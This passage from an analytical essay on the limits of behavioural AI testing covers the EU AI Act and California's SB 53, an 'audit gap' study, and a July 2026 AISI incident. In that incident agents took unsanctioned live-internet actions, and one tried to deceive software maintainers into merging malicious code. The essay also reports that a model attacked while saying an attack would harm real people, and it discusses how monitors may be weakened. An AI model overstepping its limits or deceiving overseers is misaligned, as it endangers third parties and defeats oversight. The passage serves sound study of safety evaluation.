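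Anthropic limited a later null result to what it had searched. After four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, it scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic reported that this process found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

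That sentence describes a search, so its weight as evidence depends on how good the search was. Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search was good. But even if those four were a random sample of such incidents, the zero-failure bound allows a miss rate of up to 53%, and they may have been the easiest to find. Planting a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of the miss rate.

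### What Article 55 and SB 53 require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". They must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

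California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

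Both laws require developers to look for risks, reduce them and tell people about them. Black-box tests can help developers meet these requirements. Neither law requires proof that a model has no dangerous flaw, so compliance does not prove that a model is safe.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, try to measure this problem across 21 laws, guidelines and other documents. Seventeen are governance instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and four are there for comparison, among them a vetoed Californian bill and the developers' own safety frameworks. For each document they compare two levels of access to a model:

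- the access that the evidence accepted under the document assumes
- the access that independent evaluators can routinely get

The distance between the two is the "audit gap". Green means evaluators can already check the relevant claims, amber means they could check them in part or with special access, and red means they would need access that independent evaluators don't currently have. Sixteen documents are amber and three are red. Singapore's testing framework is partly green, because most of its claims concern specific, measurable properties. A United Nations resolution has no rating.

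The ratings don't quite follow from the definition. Seth and Sankarapu list the same accepted evidence for Article 55 and SB 53, the model's outputs and documents about it, and they apply one rule for what evaluators can get. The two laws should therefore have the same gap, yet Article 55 is rated amber and SB 53 red. They explain the red rating by saying that nobody can verify the absence of hidden objectives from outputs and documents. SB 53 doesn't explicitly ask for that, but Seth and Sankarapu treat it as an assumption behind the law. They acknowledge that a developer can comply with SB 53 while the gap remains, that part of their coding is judgement, and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary texts.

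They are also wrong that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in the earlier, vetoed bill. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a scientific one, to be careful about claiming that a model cannot do something because their testers did not find it.

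Their central argument doesn't depend on the colours. It applies Santos-Grueiro's point about models that look alike under test to hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a capability is present and for bounding bias or robustness under specified conditions. This seems right as long as "robustness" means robustness over a stated set of shifts. They want laws to separate such claims from claims that something is absent, and want evaluators to add evidence from inside the model. For example, a developer would have to supply a probe that scores at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and evidence that changing the relevant internal components changes the behaviour.

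The proposed trial would leave much of the original problem unsolved because it covers only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which a verifier must be able to check on held-out examples. That includes "the model refuses to help with bioweapons" but excludes "the model has no hidden objectives", which was the main example of a claim that tests can't support. Seth and Sankarapu say that if internal evidence can't meet the standard, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

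### The July 2026 test runs

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, allows a comparison of all four claims. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

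Nine of the 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
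| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The 8.2% is an average across models, not the failure rate of any one of them. It depends on how often AISI ran each model, and more runs of Mythos 5 would have raised it. The other five models had no failures, but this is weak evidence about each one. If each had about nine runs, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate is 28%.

The real uncertainty is greater than the table shows, because the formula assumes that the runs are independent. AISI found that one agent had left public messages and accounts behind, which later agents discovered and used. If this dependence made the 122 runs equivalent to only 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

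The runs prove that Mythos 5 can act this way without being told to, though one run would have been enough to prove that. They also support an estimate that it does so in very roughly one run in five under AISI's unusual conditions. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope, but in others the agent went out of bounds even when it had what it needed.

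AISI tested the models with open internet access and the filters disabled to measure the most they could do. This suited an inability argument, which needs strong elicitation, but it made the test a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, where the filters are on and the tasks are different. AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. A developer who wants to support claims about both inability and the rate in ordinary use needs two sets of tests.

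A later experiment shows how much the starting point matters. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the task from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is consistent with the 21%, because most of AISI's runs may never have reached such a point.

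Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs in 43. In AISI's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a tester who had only asked the question would have recorded a reassuring answer. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

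Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the agent believes it is in a simulation, when its actions may reveal little about what it would do in earnest. The July incident supports this recommendation, because the targets were real and the agent's belief that it was in a simulation, if it had one, did not protect them.

### In defence of current practice

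AISI's experience is also a good argument for testing. The institute found a serious fault before wider use revealed it, then tightened its internet controls and began to build live monitoring. These steps did not require a certificate, because a developer can act on a fault found in testing without knowing how many others remain.

Tests can also support comparisons between models, which are useful to a company choosing one for work similar to the test. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same failure rate and the runs were independent, the chance that Sol would account for at most one of their 10 bad runs would be under 2%. That is fair evidence of a difference under AISI's conditions, but it is weakened because agents reused one another's work, so the runs were not fully independent.

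Defenders of current practice add that tests are only one of several safeguards. Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in 21% of runs and a monitor blocks 95% of the attempts. An attempt then succeeds in about 1% of runs, and the developer can add a human check for the most dangerous actions. This is often called a control argument, and it doesn't require the model to be well behaved. AISI (2026) likewise says of its own tests that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

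However, the 95% has to hold for the attempts this agent will make, so the monitor needs testing under the same kinds of shift as the model. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications in a model's reasoning could make monitoring harder. In July, several attempts came close to succeeding. AISI says human vigilance stopped them, not a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

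The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that performance in pre-release tests doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. OpenAI's replays of real conversations suggest that forecasts can be more reliable than that for ordinary traffic, but it remains difficult to forecast how agents will behave on long tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting agents based on Mythos Preview work more widely inside the company, yet the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute still considers pre-release tests necessary, but would put more weight on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated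 decisions about whether the model may stay in use.
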